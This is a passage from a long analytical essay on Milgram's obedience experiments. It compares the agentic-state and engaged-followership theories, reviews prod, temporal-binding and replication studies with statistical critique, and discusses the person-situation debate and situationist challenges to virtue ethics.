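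The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher proposed *engaged followership* as an alternative to the agentic state. (Nick Haslam, who led the regression analysis of Milgram's conditions, is a different person.) In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012), Haslam and Reicher describe participants as torn between the experimenter's voice and the learner's. On this account, participants continue if they identify more with the experimenter as a representative of science, a cause they share, and stop if they identify more with the learner as a fellow member of the public. In *Questioning authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney add that people who cause harm this way know what they are doing and are convinced that it is right.

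In Milgram's theory, an obedient person has handed the decision over to the experimenter, and the purpose of the shocks hardly matters. Under engaged followership, he makes the decision himself and needs a purpose that he thinks justifies the learner's pain.

### The same predictions for four conditions

The table derives a prediction from each theory for four of Milgram's conditions.

| Condition | Agentic state | Engaged followership | Gave 450 volts |
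|---|---|---|---|
| 18, orders by telephone | An absent authority has a weaker hold | People identify less with a scientist who is not there | 22.5% |
| 15, experimenters disagree | Nobody can be the instrument of two opposite wishes | It is no longer clear what science requires | 0% in the part Milgram reported, 20% in the other part |
| 7, peers rebel | The rebels break the authority's control | The rebels are a rival group to identify with | 10% |
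| 4, learner within reach | The learner's suffering causes more strain | People identify more with the learner | 30% |

Both theories predict less obedience than in the baseline in each of these variations, and Milgram found this, so his results cannot favour either theory. An experiment can show that a factor changes behaviour without showing how. Removing the experimenter, for example, lowered obedience, but the result doesn't show whether participants felt more responsible once he had gone, cared less about his project, or simply found it easier to refuse.

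Milgram and his critics already knew the results when they wrote, so these predictions were not much of a test of either theory. Milgram's theory also explains the last row less well, because the agentic state concerns the participant's relation to the experimenter, and he needed the added idea of strain to explain an effect of the learner's position. Engaged followership covers the participant's relation to both the experimenter and the learner. But it is harder to refute, because its supporters can redescribe any change that lowers obedience as one that made people identify more with the learner.

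### Ratings of identification

Reicher, Haslam and Joanne Smith tried to test engaged followership on Milgram's own results in 2012. They gave social psychologists and students descriptions of 15 of his conditions and asked how far each would lead participants to identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Haslam and colleagues report in *Shock Treatment* that obedience across the conditions had a strong positive correlation with estimated identification with the experimenter and a strong negative correlation with estimated identification with the learner. Obedience also had a strong positive correlation with the experimenter rating minus the learner rating.

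These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The raters were guessing how other people had felt in a laboratory some fifty years earlier. The social psychologists may have known Milgram's results. Even a rater who didn't could have guessed that few people would shock a friend, and rated identification with the experimenter low for that reason. Ratings of something else, such as how safe the learner seemed, might have correlated with obedience just as well. The correlations are also imprecise, because they rest on only fifteen conditions. A correlation of 0.7, for example, would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.9. The *Shock Treatment* paper acknowledges that estimates made after the fact limit the support for the theory, and that Milgram never measured identification.

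Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) note in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* that the social psychologists who rated condition 5 thought participants would identify more with the learner than with the experimenter. If people follow whoever they identify with more, most participants should have refused, yet 65 per cent obeyed. This is a good objection to that simple rule. It is a weaker objection to the claim that obedience rises with relative identification, because a rating of 4 for the experimenter and 5 for the learner need not mean that the learner had more influence. But without the simple rule, the theory can only predict how the conditions will rank, not the point at which people will refuse.

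### The fourth prod

Milgram's fourth prod, "You have no other choice, you must go on", is the only one that is plainly an order. One of his participants answered it with "If this were Russia maybe, but not in America". If people obey because they have become instruments of the experimenter, an order should work at least as well as a polite request. In Burger's replication, 64 per cent of participants continued after the first prod, 46 per cent after the second, 10 per cent after the third and none after the fourth. Jarrett (2011), in *Rethinking Milgram’s obedience studies*, reports that this result made Burger's team question whether the experiments are about obedience at all.

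But only people who have already refused three times hear the fourth prod. If 100 reluctant people went through the sequence once at Burger's rates, 64 would continue after the first prod and about 17 would hear the fourth. Those 17 would be the most determined, and they might have refused whatever the experimenter said next.

In *Nothing by mere authority* (2014), Haslam, Reicher and Birney removed this confound by giving each participant only one of the prods, repeatedly. They replaced the shocks with an online task in which participants had to choose an insulting word for each of 30 groups shown in photographs. The first was the Ku Klux Klan and the last was a family walking in a park, and the task became more unpleasant as the groups became nicer. After every photograph, participants read their prod and clicked to continue or stop. Each condition had 25 participants.

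| Prod | Average photographs completed | Finished all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| "Please continue" | 21.7 | 24% |
| "The experiment requires that you continue" | 26.9 | 64% |
| "It is absolutely essential that you continue" | 23.0 | 56% |
| "You have no other choice, you must continue" | 19.5 | 44% |

The appeal to the experiment worked best, as engaged followership predicts. Participants who received it completed about seven more photographs than those who received the order, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers conclude that people do not naturally obey orders.

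Their own figures are less clear about this, because the order was not uniquely ineffective once it no longer came last. More people finished when ordered to (44 per cent) than when politely asked (24 per cent), although with groups this small the interval for the difference runs from −6 to 46 points. A separate group of 25 people had rated how much each prod resembled an order, and these ratings had almost no correlation with whether participants finished (0.05).

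It is also unclear why the second prod did best. Raters scored it highest both for referring to science and for giving a justification, and the two ratings correlated perfectly across the four prods. People may need a reason to continue, whether or not the reason is scientific. If the prod worked through identification with science, participants who read it might have reported more identification afterwards. They did not, although only 68 of the 100 participants answered those questions, and people who had lost patience with the study were presumably less likely to answer.

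Grzyb and Dolinski think the failure of the fourth prod in the laboratory is compatible with the agentic state. A boss's polite request can work as an order. The fourth prod also contradicts the assurance that participants may leave at any time, which people in Grzyb and Dolinski's own experiment had in writing. Someone who is told he has no choice, just after being told he does, may rebel because the experimenter has broken an agreement.

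### Varying the science

Changing how scientific the project seems is a more direct test of engaged followership. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) used the same photographs and told some participants they were helping neuroscience and others they were helping social science. The researchers expected neuroscience to seem more scientific and so to keep people going for longer.

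In the first study, with 198 postgraduates, the neuroscience group completed more photographs than the social science group, averaging 22.8 against 18.1. In the second, the averages were 27.5 and 25.8, but only after the researchers had dropped 124 of the 520 participants because their comments did not clearly show that they had understood the task. One of the researchers judged the comments without knowing who was in which group, which guards against bias. There was no difference between the groups when everyone was included.

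The third study had 382 participants, enough to detect an effect somewhat smaller than the first one, and again found no difference. Participants still rated neuroscience as the "harder" science, but they rated it and social science as equally important. Birney and colleagues collected the data in December 2020 and suggest that the pandemic had raised the standing of social science. Without the same ratings from before the pandemic, there is no way to tell whether its standing had changed.

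In the fourth study, the researchers gave everyone the same description and asked 306 people afterwards how scientific the study had seemed. These ratings had a correlation of 0.01 with the number of photographs people completed. Birney and colleagues emphasise indirect links, in which people who found the study more scientific were happier to have taken part, and happier people had completed more photographs. But participants gave both ratings after finishing or quitting, so those who completed more may have been happier because they had not felt driven to quit.

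Evidence from Milgram's own participants has the same problem. In *'Happy to have been of service'*, Haslam, Reicher and colleagues argue that participants' later comments are most striking for how pleased they were to have taken part. By then Milgram had praised their contribution to science, so the comments could reflect his praise as much as their reasons for continuing. In interviews recorded right after the sessions, 11 of 46 obedient participants said unprompted that they had continued because the experiment was important. More than twice as many said they had been following instructions.

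### Measuring a loss of felt agency

The agentic state is also hard to observe, because people who have harmed someone have a motive to say that they were only obeying orders. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) therefore used the same indirect measure as in the later experiments on commanders and agents. Participants estimate the delay between a key press and a tone, which seems shorter when they feel that they caused the tone. Researchers call this effect *temporal binding* and calculate it as

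binding = actual delay − estimated delay

If the delay is 500 milliseconds, and a person estimates 400 after a free choice and 430 after an order, their binding (the amount by which they underestimate the delay) falls from 100 to 70 milliseconds. Psychologists take this drop as a sign that the person feels less strongly that they caused the outcome.

Caspar's participants took turns harming each other for small amounts of money, some by taking money from their partner and others by giving real, mildly painful shocks. Sometimes they chose freely, and sometimes the experimenter stood over them and gave orders. They pressed a key either way, but binding was weaker when they followed orders. Discover magazine reported that orders also reduced the brain activity involved in processing the outcome of an action.

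This is the best evidence that something like Milgram's agentic state exists, because participants had no obvious way to fake it. It does not show that the state makes people obey. Almost everyone in these experiments obeyed, so the researchers could not compare binding between people who obeyed and people who refused. Felt agency may fall simply because someone else has made the decision. In later experiments on commanders and agents, Caspar and colleagues found that orders weakened binding whether or not the key press led to a shock, which supports this reading. An engaged follower who willingly does as the scientist asks might show the same fall.

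The effect also differed in size between junior cadets and civilian students in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020). In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (2021), Caspar, Beyer and colleagues repeated the task with 25 people in a brain scanner and found no average effect. Binding was 73 milliseconds after free choices and 74 after orders. For the 25 who did the task outside the scanner, it was 192 milliseconds after free choices and 176 after orders. The interval for that 16-millisecond fall was roughly −1 to 33, so groups of this size may be too small to measure the effect reliably.

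In the scanner, participants' ratings of their responsibility nevertheless fell by more than 60 per cent when they followed orders. They may have been making excuses, or the indirect measure may miss part of what people mean by responsibility. They may also have been answering fairly, because the experimenter had decided who got a shock, and a person can recognise this without entering an agentic state.

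Milgram asked his participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski report that disobedient participants blamed mainly themselves, while obedient ones assigned the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than themselves. If the obedient participants had handed over all responsibility, they should have assigned him far more. But they answered after the session, when they had had time to blame themselves, and may have felt differently while pressing the switches.

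### Teaching the learner before testing him

In their own experiment, Grzyb and Dolinski changed the participant's relation to the learner. They pointed out that Milgram's "teacher" only tests the learner and never teaches him. A real teacher is partly to blame when a student fails, so Grzyb and Dolinski expected participants who had taught the learner to feel more responsible and obey less.

The study had 80 participants in Poland, 40 in each condition, and used Burger's shortened procedure, which ends at the tenth switch (150 volts). In the examiner condition, the learner spent eight minutes alone memorising pairs of syllables. In the teacher condition, the participant spent those eight minutes teaching him, until he answered quickly and without mistakes. The rest of the session was the same in both conditions.

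| | Reached 150 volts | Median number of prods |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 36 of 40 (90%) | 0 |
| Teachers | 31 of 40 (77.5%) | 0.5 |

The difference in obedience is 12.5 points, with an interval from −3 to 28, so it could easily be due to chance. The experimenter had to prod the teachers more often, and this difference was statistically significant (p = 0.025). Teaching therefore seems to have made people more hesitant, but the experiment does not establish that it made them more likely to refuse.

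It also doesn't establish that responsibility was the reason. Teachers had spent time with the learner and may have grown to like him. Grzyb and Dolinski doubt that this mattered, because participants in other studies had chatted with the learner beforehand and obeyed just as much, but they agree that a proper test needs a group that does something else with him, such as a crossword. Teachers had also just watched him answer every question correctly, so when he began to make mistakes, they had more reason than the examiners to think that the shocks were confusing him.

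Engaged followership gives no clear prediction for this experiment. Someone who has taught the learner has done more for the scientific project and might identify more with it, but he has also worked alongside the learner and might identify more with the learner. Grzyb and Dolinski fairly count this against the theory, but they did not measure responsibility, so their preferred explanation is also a guess about the process.

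### Objections to both theories

Both theories describe a participant who has in some sense been won over, whether by authority or by science, but the recordings contain a great deal of argument. Gibson treats the sessions as a contest of persuasion in which the experimenter improvised and participants bargained with him. This bargaining does not fit the agentic state theory, which treats the participant as a passive instrument. Grzyb and Dolinski use the experimenter's extra arguments against engaged followership, because a committed follower should not need so much persuading.

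In *Obedience without orders*, Gibson also questions whether the failure of the fourth prod shows that participants were not obeying. It does so only if obedience means responding to direct commands. People can also submit to an authority that gives no direct commands, as most do when they wait at a red light on an empty road. If obedience includes such cases, the prod studies show that Milgram's participants did not respond to blunt orders, but leave open whether they were obeying the experimenter.

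Kaposi and Sumeghy found that obedient participants often broke the rules of the memory test, which is a problem for both theories. As Robbins remarks, people who ignored the five-step procedure were poor agents. They also did little to serve science, since a learner who cannot hear the question cannot show whether punishment helps him learn. Supporters of either theory can reply that stress made people careless, but then neither theory explains much about what participants were doing during the most painful part of the session.

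Engaged followership also has difficulty explaining a recent experiment, cited by Grzyb and Dolinski, in which people obeyed just as much when they thought the memory study was a commercial marketing test as when they thought it was scientific. The lower obedience in Bridgeport, which Haslam and Reicher cite as support for their theory, could have been due to chance.

Other processes also fit Milgram's results. Participants may have dreaded a face-to-face confrontation. Grzyb and Dolinski describe an analysis in which an average of 55 per cent of people continued to the end in conditions where stopping meant openly defying the experimenter, compared with 11 per cent in conditions where it did not. A person who continues to avoid a confrontation may feel fully responsible and think the experiment worthless. In Scientific American, Niemi, Machery and Doris suggest that participants shifted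 the blame, sometimes onto the learner. They quote one participant who was disgusted that the learner would not cooperate.

### An experiment that would separate them

To separate the two theories, researchers need a situation where the theories predict different behaviour. They could independently vary who is responsible for the learner and whether the study seems worthwhile. The experimenter would tell half of the participants that he takes full responsibility for the learner, and the other half that they must take it themselves. Within each group, half would hear that the study could improve the teaching of children with reading difficulties, and the rest would hear that it was a routine exercise whose results nobody would use.

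| | Worthwhile project | Pointless project |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter responsible | Both theories: more obedience | Agentic state: more. Engaged followership: less |
| Participant responsible | Agentic state: less. Engaged followership: more | Both theories: less obedience |

The result would favour Milgram if only responsibility mattered, and Haslam and Reicher if only the project did. If both mattered, each theory would be partly right. With about 50 people in each of the four groups, the researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 20 percentage points for either factor. Detecting an interaction of that size would take about four times as many people.

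The main danger, which Orne and Holland identified, is that an experimenter who refuses responsibility sounds less certain that the shocks are safe, so people might stop because they were more afraid for the learner. People who are told to take responsibility might also stop for fear of being sued, as may have happened in the Dutch experiment on legal liability. The experimenter would therefore have to give every group the same assurance about safety and rule out any legal risk to participants.

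The researchers would also have to measure felt responsibility and identification before participants knew how their session would end, for example after the fifth shock. The questions might make people hesitate, so the researchers should ask only a randomly chosen half of each group and compare how far the two halves go.

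## Situational effects compared with personality correlations

Neither the agentic state nor engaged followership predicts which people within a condition will refuse. In condition 1, 14 of 40 men refused, although all got the same orders and heard the same pounding on the wall. Personality is an obvious explanation for the difference, but in 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* that personality tests predict behaviour poorly, and many psychologists inferred that situations must explain most of what people do.

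### Why weak traits do not imply strong situations

Mischel's evidence consisted of correlations. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, quotes the passage in which Mischel coined the term "personality coefficient" for the correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 that researchers kept finding between a trait measured by questionnaire and almost any behaviour measured another way. The psychologist Richard Nisbett later raised the upper limit to 0.40.

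Behaviour in one situation was also a poor guide to behaviour in another. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, describes a 1929 study in which Theodore Newcomb observed 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, recording, for example, how much each boy talked at meals and how often he played alone. The average correlation in behaviour between situations was about 0.14.

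Squaring the correlation between a trait and a behaviour gives the share of the variation in that behaviour that the trait accounts for, so a trait with a correlation of 0.30 accounts for 9 per cent. Funder complains that writers assigned the other 91 per cent to the situation without measuring any situation. That remainder includes everything the test missed, such as other traits, passing moods, measurement error and chance.

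Suppose a personality test had a correlation of 0.30 with obedience in Milgram's Condition 1. The test would leave 91 per cent of the variation in obedience unexplained. It would be a mistake to attribute that variation to differences between situations, which could explain almost none of it because all 40 men were in the same situation.

Correlations of this size are also to be expected if behaviour has many causes. If ten independent and equally strong influences completely determined behaviour, each would account for 10 per cent of the variation and have a correlation of only 0.32 with behaviour.

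### Classic experiments on the same scale

In 1983 Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of four well-known situational experiments into correlations: Milgram's work, the Good Samaritan study, and experiments by Festinger and Carlsmith and by Darley and Latané. Festinger and Carlsmith had paid students to tell someone that a dull task was enjoyable, and those paid less came to like the task more. Darley and Latané had varied how many other people seemed to be listening when a participant heard someone having a seizure. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter from Funder's textbook, gives the figures.

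| Experiment | What varied | Behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festinger and Carlsmith | Payment | Attitude change | −0.36 |
| Darley and Batson | Hurry | Helping | −0.39 |
| Darley and Latané | Number of bystanders | Helping | −0.38 |
| Milgram | Isolation of the victim | Obedience | 0.42 |
| Milgram | Proximity of the authority | Obedience | 0.36 |

These correlations are about as large as 0.40, the upper limit that critics had set for personality. If a correlation of that size is too small to matter, then so are some of the most famous situational effects.

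The conversion is simple when there are two conditions and two outcomes. In condition 1, where the learner was in the next room, 26 people obeyed and 14 refused. In condition 4, where he was within reach, 12 obeyed and 28 refused. The correlation is

r = (26 × 28 − 14 × 12) / √(40 × 40 × 38 × 42) = 560 / 1,598 = 0.35

The numbers under the root are the sizes of the two groups and the totals who obeyed and refused. Squaring 0.35 gives only 12 per cent of the variation, which sounds negligible for a change that cut obedience by more than half. The share of correct guesses is a more intuitive measure. Someone who guessed that everyone in condition 1 obeyed and everyone in condition 4 refused would be right about 54 of the 80 people, or 67.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. By the same reasoning, W. W. Norton equates a correlation of 0.40 with 70 per cent accuracy.

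### The choice of levels

The correlation of 0.35 depends on Milgram's choice of distances as well as on his participants. The next table shows the same calculation for other pairs of conditions, with 40 people in each condition.

| Conditions compared | Obedience rates | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, pounding or spoken protests | 65% and 62.5% | 0.03 |
| 1 and 4, learner next door or within reach | 65% and 30% | 0.35 |
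| 5 and 18, experimenter present or on the telephone | 65% and 22.5% | 0.43 |
| 5 and 7, no peers or rebellious peers | 65% and 10% | 0.57 |
| 13 and 14, peer presses the switches or participant chooses the shock | 92.5% and 2.5% | 0.90 |

One could pick pairs from this series to argue that situations hardly matter or that they explain nearly everything. Even for a single factor, the result depends on which levels the researcher includes. In the Good Samaritan experiment, the correlation between hurry and whether a student helped was −0.37 across all 40 students. Leaving out the 22 in moderate hurry changes it to −0.55.

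The correlation also depends on how obedience is measured. Across all four of Milgram's proximity conditions, scoring obedience as yes or no gives a correlation of 0.29, well below Funder and Ozer's 0.42. They probably used the level of the last shock each person gave.

Personality correlations also depend on the range of personalities tested, but researchers usually take whatever range their volunteers have. If they tested only extremely agreeable and extremely disagreeable people, they would probably find larger correlations. Funder and Ozer's comparison therefore refutes the claim that personality effects are trivial compared with situational ones, but it cannot show that the two are equally strong.

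Their examples were also famous partly because the effects were large. A review by Richard, Bond and Stokes-Zoota (2003) found an average correlation of 0.21 in social psychology, and W. W. Norton reports that about two-thirds of the effects fell between 0.06 and 0.36. The average is only a rough guide to the power of situations, because the review also included differences between groups of people, such as women smiling more than men, and because the manipulations psychologists chose to study are not a representative sample of the situations people encounter.

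### Who obeys in the same situation

Milgram thought that obedience had a complex basis in personality but admitted that he had not found it. In *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015) looked for it among people who had taken part in a French version of his experiment staged as a television game show. The host, played by a television weather forecaster, urged contestants to give another player shocks of up to 460 volts for wrong answers.

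The researchers pooled three versions of the show in which the host stayed on stage. In each version, between 72 and 81 per cent of participants had obeyed to the end. Eight months later, an interviewer telephoned the participants for what seemed to be an unrelated opinion poll, and 66 completed a personality questionnaire.

People who scored higher on conscientiousness, which includes self-discipline and a sense of duty, had tended to give stronger shocks. The correlation was 0.34, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.11 to 0.54. For agreeableness it was 0.26, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.47. The correlations for extraversion, neuroticism and openness were close to zero. People further to the political right had also tended to give stronger shocks, with a correlation of 0.32.

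The result suggests that agreeable people more often gave way to the host, although agreeableness could also have led them to spare the man in the chair. Participants could not please both, and the host may have had more influence because she was beside them and he was out of sight.

These estimates are imprecise, partly because only about 16 of the 69 people in the pooled versions had stopped early. Participants also answered the questionnaire after the experiment, so obeying might have led some to see themselves as more dutiful. Bègue and colleagues consider a large change unlikely because personality is fairly stable. They also cite a 2012 experiment in which standard personality measures did not distinguish people who obeyed an unethical request from those who disobeyed.

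Even so, the French results are evidence against a strong form of situationism. *Indispensability of Character* (2001) describes this form as the view that people in the same situation will act much alike, apart from random variation. If traits predict who stops, the variation is not entirely random.

### The case against robust character traits

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used situational experiments to challenge virtue ethics, the approach to morality that asks what sort of person one should be. Their target is what Doris and Stich (2012), in *As a Matter of Fact*, call a *robust trait*. Someone with robust compassion, for example, will reliably act compassionately across many different situations that call for it, including some that make it difficult. The argument goes roughly as follows:

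1. If robust traits typically governed behaviour, people would act in line with them across a wide range of situations.
2. Experiments show that small, morally unimportant changes in a situation can greatly alter how people behave.
3. In ordinary life, most people encounter situations that make widely different demands on them.
4. Their behaviour therefore varies more than robust traits would allow, so such traits do not typically govern it.

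Milgram's results only partly support the second premise, because having a scientist order someone to continue, or having two colleagues refuse, is a substantial change in the situation. Studies of trivial influences provide better evidence. Doris and Stich cite one in which 88 per cent of people who had just found a dime helped a woman pick up dropped papers, compared with 4 per cent of those who had not. In another, 80 per cent of people helped an apparently injured man at normal noise levels, but only 15 per cent did when a lawnmower was running nearby. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* (2006) acknowledges that prominent findings in social psychology have failed to replicate, but replies that the argument relies on a broad trend rather than a few studies.

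Doris and Stich accept that people have lasting differences in how they tend to behave. They reject the situationist conclusion that critics often attribute to them, that character traits do not exist. Harman (2009), in *Skepticism about Character Traits*, also denies that psychology has shown there are no traits, and claims only that the experiments should make people less confident that traits obviously exist.

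Harman argues that people judge one another's character on too little evidence and overlook the situation, which is called the *fundamental attribution error*. If so, the everyday impression that people have stable characters is weak evidence that they do. Clarke replies in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits* that errors found in the laboratory may not be common in ordinary life. Harman also dismisses personality psychology as the study of what people believe about character, but that does not describe the French study, which compared traits with the shocks people actually gave.

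### Averages and rank order

One reply is that a trait describes what a person does in general. In 1979 the psychologist Seymour Epstein argued that behaviour averaged over many occasions is much more predictable than a single act, because the peculiarities of each occasion tend to cancel out. If r is the correlation between any two comparable occasions, the correlation between averages over two separate sets of k occasions is

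kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With Newcomb's correlation of 0.14 and 20 occasions in each set, this gives a correlation of 2.8/3.66, or 0.77, between the two averages. So a boy's average over 20 occasions was a good guide to his average over another 20, even though his behaviour at one meal could be a poor guide to his behaviour at the next activity.

A related reply distinguishes absolute from relative consistency. W. W. Norton gives the example of someone who talks less in a queue at a government office than at a party, but is the most talkative in both places. Similarly, a change in Milgram's procedure could make everyone stop 100 volts earlier without changing who went furthest. His data cannot show whether this happened, because he tested each participant in only one condition.

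These replies defend traits as psychologists usually measure them, but they are a weaker defence of virtue ethics. If 65 per cent of people obey in condition 5 and 2.5 per cent in condition 14, and the groups are comparable, at least 62.5 per cent of people would give 450 volts in one condition but not in the other. Someone who is kinder than most people, or kind on average, may be among them, so neither is enough for robust compassion.

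Some defenders of virtue ethics accept that virtue is rare, which is consistent with most of Milgram's participants obeying. Doris and Stich answer that a theory of rare virtue has less to offer ordinary moral education. Those who refused are not clear examples of robust virtue either, because Milgram observed each of them in only one situation.

### How a person sees the situation

Mischel objected to averaging for a different reason. He imagined two people who are equally aggressive on average, one towards people he has power over and the other towards people who have power over him. Averaging makes them look the same, although they differ in a way that matters to the people around them. Mischel proposed describing people by stable "if–then" patterns, which depend on how each person interprets a situation and what they want from it.

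He and his colleagues looked for such patterns at another summer camp. A child's aggression when other children teased him did not strongly predict his aggression when an adult warned him. In an earlier study of college students, behaviour varied a great deal between kinds of situation but was stable within each kind. Inconsistency between two situations is therefore weak evidence against a trait if the person sees the situations as different.

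Philosophers have defended virtue with a similar reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Adams and Rachana Kamtekar argue that a change in behaviour can be a reasonable response to changing demands. Croom defends the hurried seminary students in this way. Similarly, a participant who trusted Milgram's experimenter to keep the learner safe might not have seen the session as a test of compassion. *Errors about errors* (2002) accepts the experimental data but argues that the situations were inadequate tests of people's traits.

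This reply is much weaker for trivial influences, since not finding a dime is no reason not to help a woman pick up her papers. People can also use it to explain away any inconsistency after the fact, unless researchers measure how people see a situation before observing what they do. Narrowing a trait until it fits one kind of situation also makes it explain less. Funder points out that explaining someone's dominance in business meetings by a tendency to be dominant in business meetings adds almost nothing.

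If–then patterns are also harder to measure than general tendencies, because researchers find them by subtracting a person's average behaviour, and the remainder includes a lot of random error. Funder cites a 2008 study in which general tendencies had a stability of about 0.80 and if–then patterns only about 0.30, the top of the range Mischel had given for the personality coefficient.

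## Which situational effects have replicated

The philosophers' case against robust character traits rests partly on experiments in which trivial influences, such as finding a dime, appeared to change people's behavior. That case is much weaker if the effects don't replicate. A common view is that the effects of strong manipulations replicate but those of subtle ones often don't. A *strong manipulation* is one that participants notice and must respond to, such as an order to continue. A *subtle manipulation* is a cue meant to affect people without their noticing it, such as words about old age hidden in a language puzzle.

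From the start, researchers who used hidden cues described them as unnoticed, because that was the point of their experiments. But the idea that such cues replicate badly became popular mostly after some well-known failed replications around 2012, so those failures can't be used to test it. The idea is also easy to defend, because anyone can call a manipulation too weak after it has failed. In a fair test, someone would sort manipulations from their descriptions alone, before seeing the replication results.

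### Stopping at 150 volts

Burger's replication is the best-known test of whether people still obey. In his main condition, 28 of 40 people (70 per cent) were ready to go on after the learner's protest at 150 volts, compared with 33 of 40 (82.5 per cent) in Milgram's condition 5. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 31 percentage points to a rise of 6, so obedience may have stayed the same since the 1960s or dropped a good deal.

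Burger's rate may also be too high. *Obedience Lite* (Elms, 2009) points out that Burger excluded people who had heard of Milgram's experiments and people who seemed likely to find the session upsetting. Both groups might have disobeyed more than most. Miller's *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)* reports that the screening removed well over half of the volunteers. Burger's sample shock was also 15 volts instead of Milgram's 45, which could have made the machine seem harmless.

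Burger stopped his experiment at 150 volts, the point where Milgram's participants most often quit. In Milgram's condition 5, 26 of the 33 people who passed 150 volts went to the end. Applying that rate to the 70 per cent of Burger's participants who were willing to continue suggests that about 55 per cent would have finished. But the rate comes from only 33 people, none of whom had gone through Burger's screening. Elms also notes that 63 per cent of the disobedient participants in Packer's analysis stopped at some other voltage. Much of the strain appeared later in the session, so Miller thinks Burger replicated only one of Milgram's two main findings, the high obedience but not the extreme tension among people who obeyed.

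Stopping at 150 volts can change the result of a comparison between conditions. Milgram's participants began to refuse much earlier in condition 2, which added spoken protests, than in condition 1, although almost equal numbers went to 450 volts. A researcher who ended both conditions at 150 volts would have concluded that the protests reduced obedience.

Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, in *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, used a similar shortened procedure in Poland. They tested 80 people aged 18 to 69, and 90 per cent pressed the tenth switch, as Smith (2017) reports in *New Milgram replication in Poland finds 90 per cent of participants willing*. This result is not directly comparable with Burger's 70 per cent. Burger counted people who were ready to continue after the learner had demanded to be let out, while the Polish researchers counted people who pressed the 150-volt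 switch, which came just before that demand in Milgram's procedure. In their later experiment on teachers and examiners, Grzyb and Doliński removed the demand. The 26-in-33 rate therefore should not be applied to the Polish participants, because it describes people who carried on after hearing the learner ask to leave.

The high obedience rate also made it hard to detect other effects. Doliński and colleagues tested whether people would be less willing to shock a woman, but only eight participants refused. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* reports that people were three times as likely to withdraw when the learner was a woman, which implies a split of about six to two. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. Milgram solved the same problem in his pilot work by making the learner protest more. Researchers who must end the session at the tenth switch have less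 room to do this.

### The same rate without the same effect

Researchers who repeat Milgram's baseline and find high obedience show that his procedure still makes many people continue. Repeating the baseline alone cannot show that any factor still has the effect he reported, because an effect is a difference between two conditions. For example, two laboratories could both find 65 per cent obedience in the baseline, but when peers rebel, one could find 10 per cent and the other 60 per cent.

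Burger also had 30 people watch a confederate refuse before they took over as teacher. Nineteen (63 per cent) were ready to go past 150 volts, 7 percentage points fewer than in his main condition. The interval for that difference runs from a fall of 29 points to a rise of 16. In Milgram's series, two rebellious peers lowered obedience by 55 points.

Miller lists three differences that could explain Burger's result. Burger used one rebel instead of Milgram's two, the refusal was less dramatic, and it came before the participant had given any shocks. The stopping point also matters, because Milgram's rebels refused at 150 and 210 volts, so most of their effect came after the point where Burger ended his sessions. Burger's result is weak evidence that Milgram's finding was wrong, but it shows that the finding doesn't extend to every peer who refuses.

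The French game show had a similar failure. For *The prescriptive power of the television host* (2012), Beauvois, Courbet and Oberlé filmed four versions of the show in a real studio before an audience of about 100.

| Version | Gave every shock |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26 of 32 (81%) |
| Production assistant objects | 14 of 19 (74%) |
| Contestants expect the show to be broadcast | 13 of 18 (72%) |
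| Host leaves the stage | 2 of 7 (29%) |

In one version of the game-show experiment by Beauvois and colleagues, the assistant ran on stage at 120 volts and asked for the game to stop because it was too immoral. The host dismissed the objection, and most contestants carried on. Obedience was 8 points lower than in the standard version, with an interval from 32 points lower to 16 points higher. Beauvois and colleagues wonder whether people today are more inclined to obey than in the 1960s. A simpler explanation is that the assistant objected alone, was not a fellow contestant, and was overruled in front of everyone. Obedience fell steeply in the Dutch experiment with the job applicant, where two colleagues rebelled.

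By the definition above, a person running on stage to stop a game is a strong manipulation, or at least an obvious one. Miller suggests that Burger's refusing peer was not forceful enough, which may be right. But if we call a refusal strong when it works and weak when it fails, we can't use the distinction to predict results. Researchers could settle the matter by randomly assigning people to see no rebels, one or two, and running the session long enough for the rebellion to take effect.

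The version without the host agrees better with Milgram, who also found much less obedience when the experimenter left. But the evidence is weak, because Beauvois and colleagues added this version partway through, when they saw that the assistant was having little effect, and gave it only to the seven remaining participants.

### Both distances in one experiment

Doliński and Grzyb ran a better test of the experimenter's absence, and of the learner's proximity, in the experiment on spatial arrangement that Grzyb described to Medical Xpress. They randomly assigned 160 people to four conditions, with the experimenter either in the participant's room or elsewhere, and the learner likewise. Milgram had never put the participant and the learner in one room and the experimenter in another. SWPS University's *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* gives these totals for people who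 pressed all ten switches:

| | In the participant's room | In another room | Difference and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | 69 of 80 (86%) | 59 of 80 (74%) | 12.5 points (0 to 25) |
| Learner | 57 of 80 (71%) | 70 of 80 (88%) | 16 points (4 to 29) |

Both effects go in the direction Milgram reported, and random assignment rules out gradual changes over time as an explanation. The evidence is stronger for the effect of the learner's position. The counts grouped by the experimenter's presence add up to 128 obedient participants and those grouped by the learner's position add up to 127, although both cover the same 160 people, so at least one count is off by one. If the count of 69 is the wrong one, the interval for the effect of the experimenter's presence includes zero.

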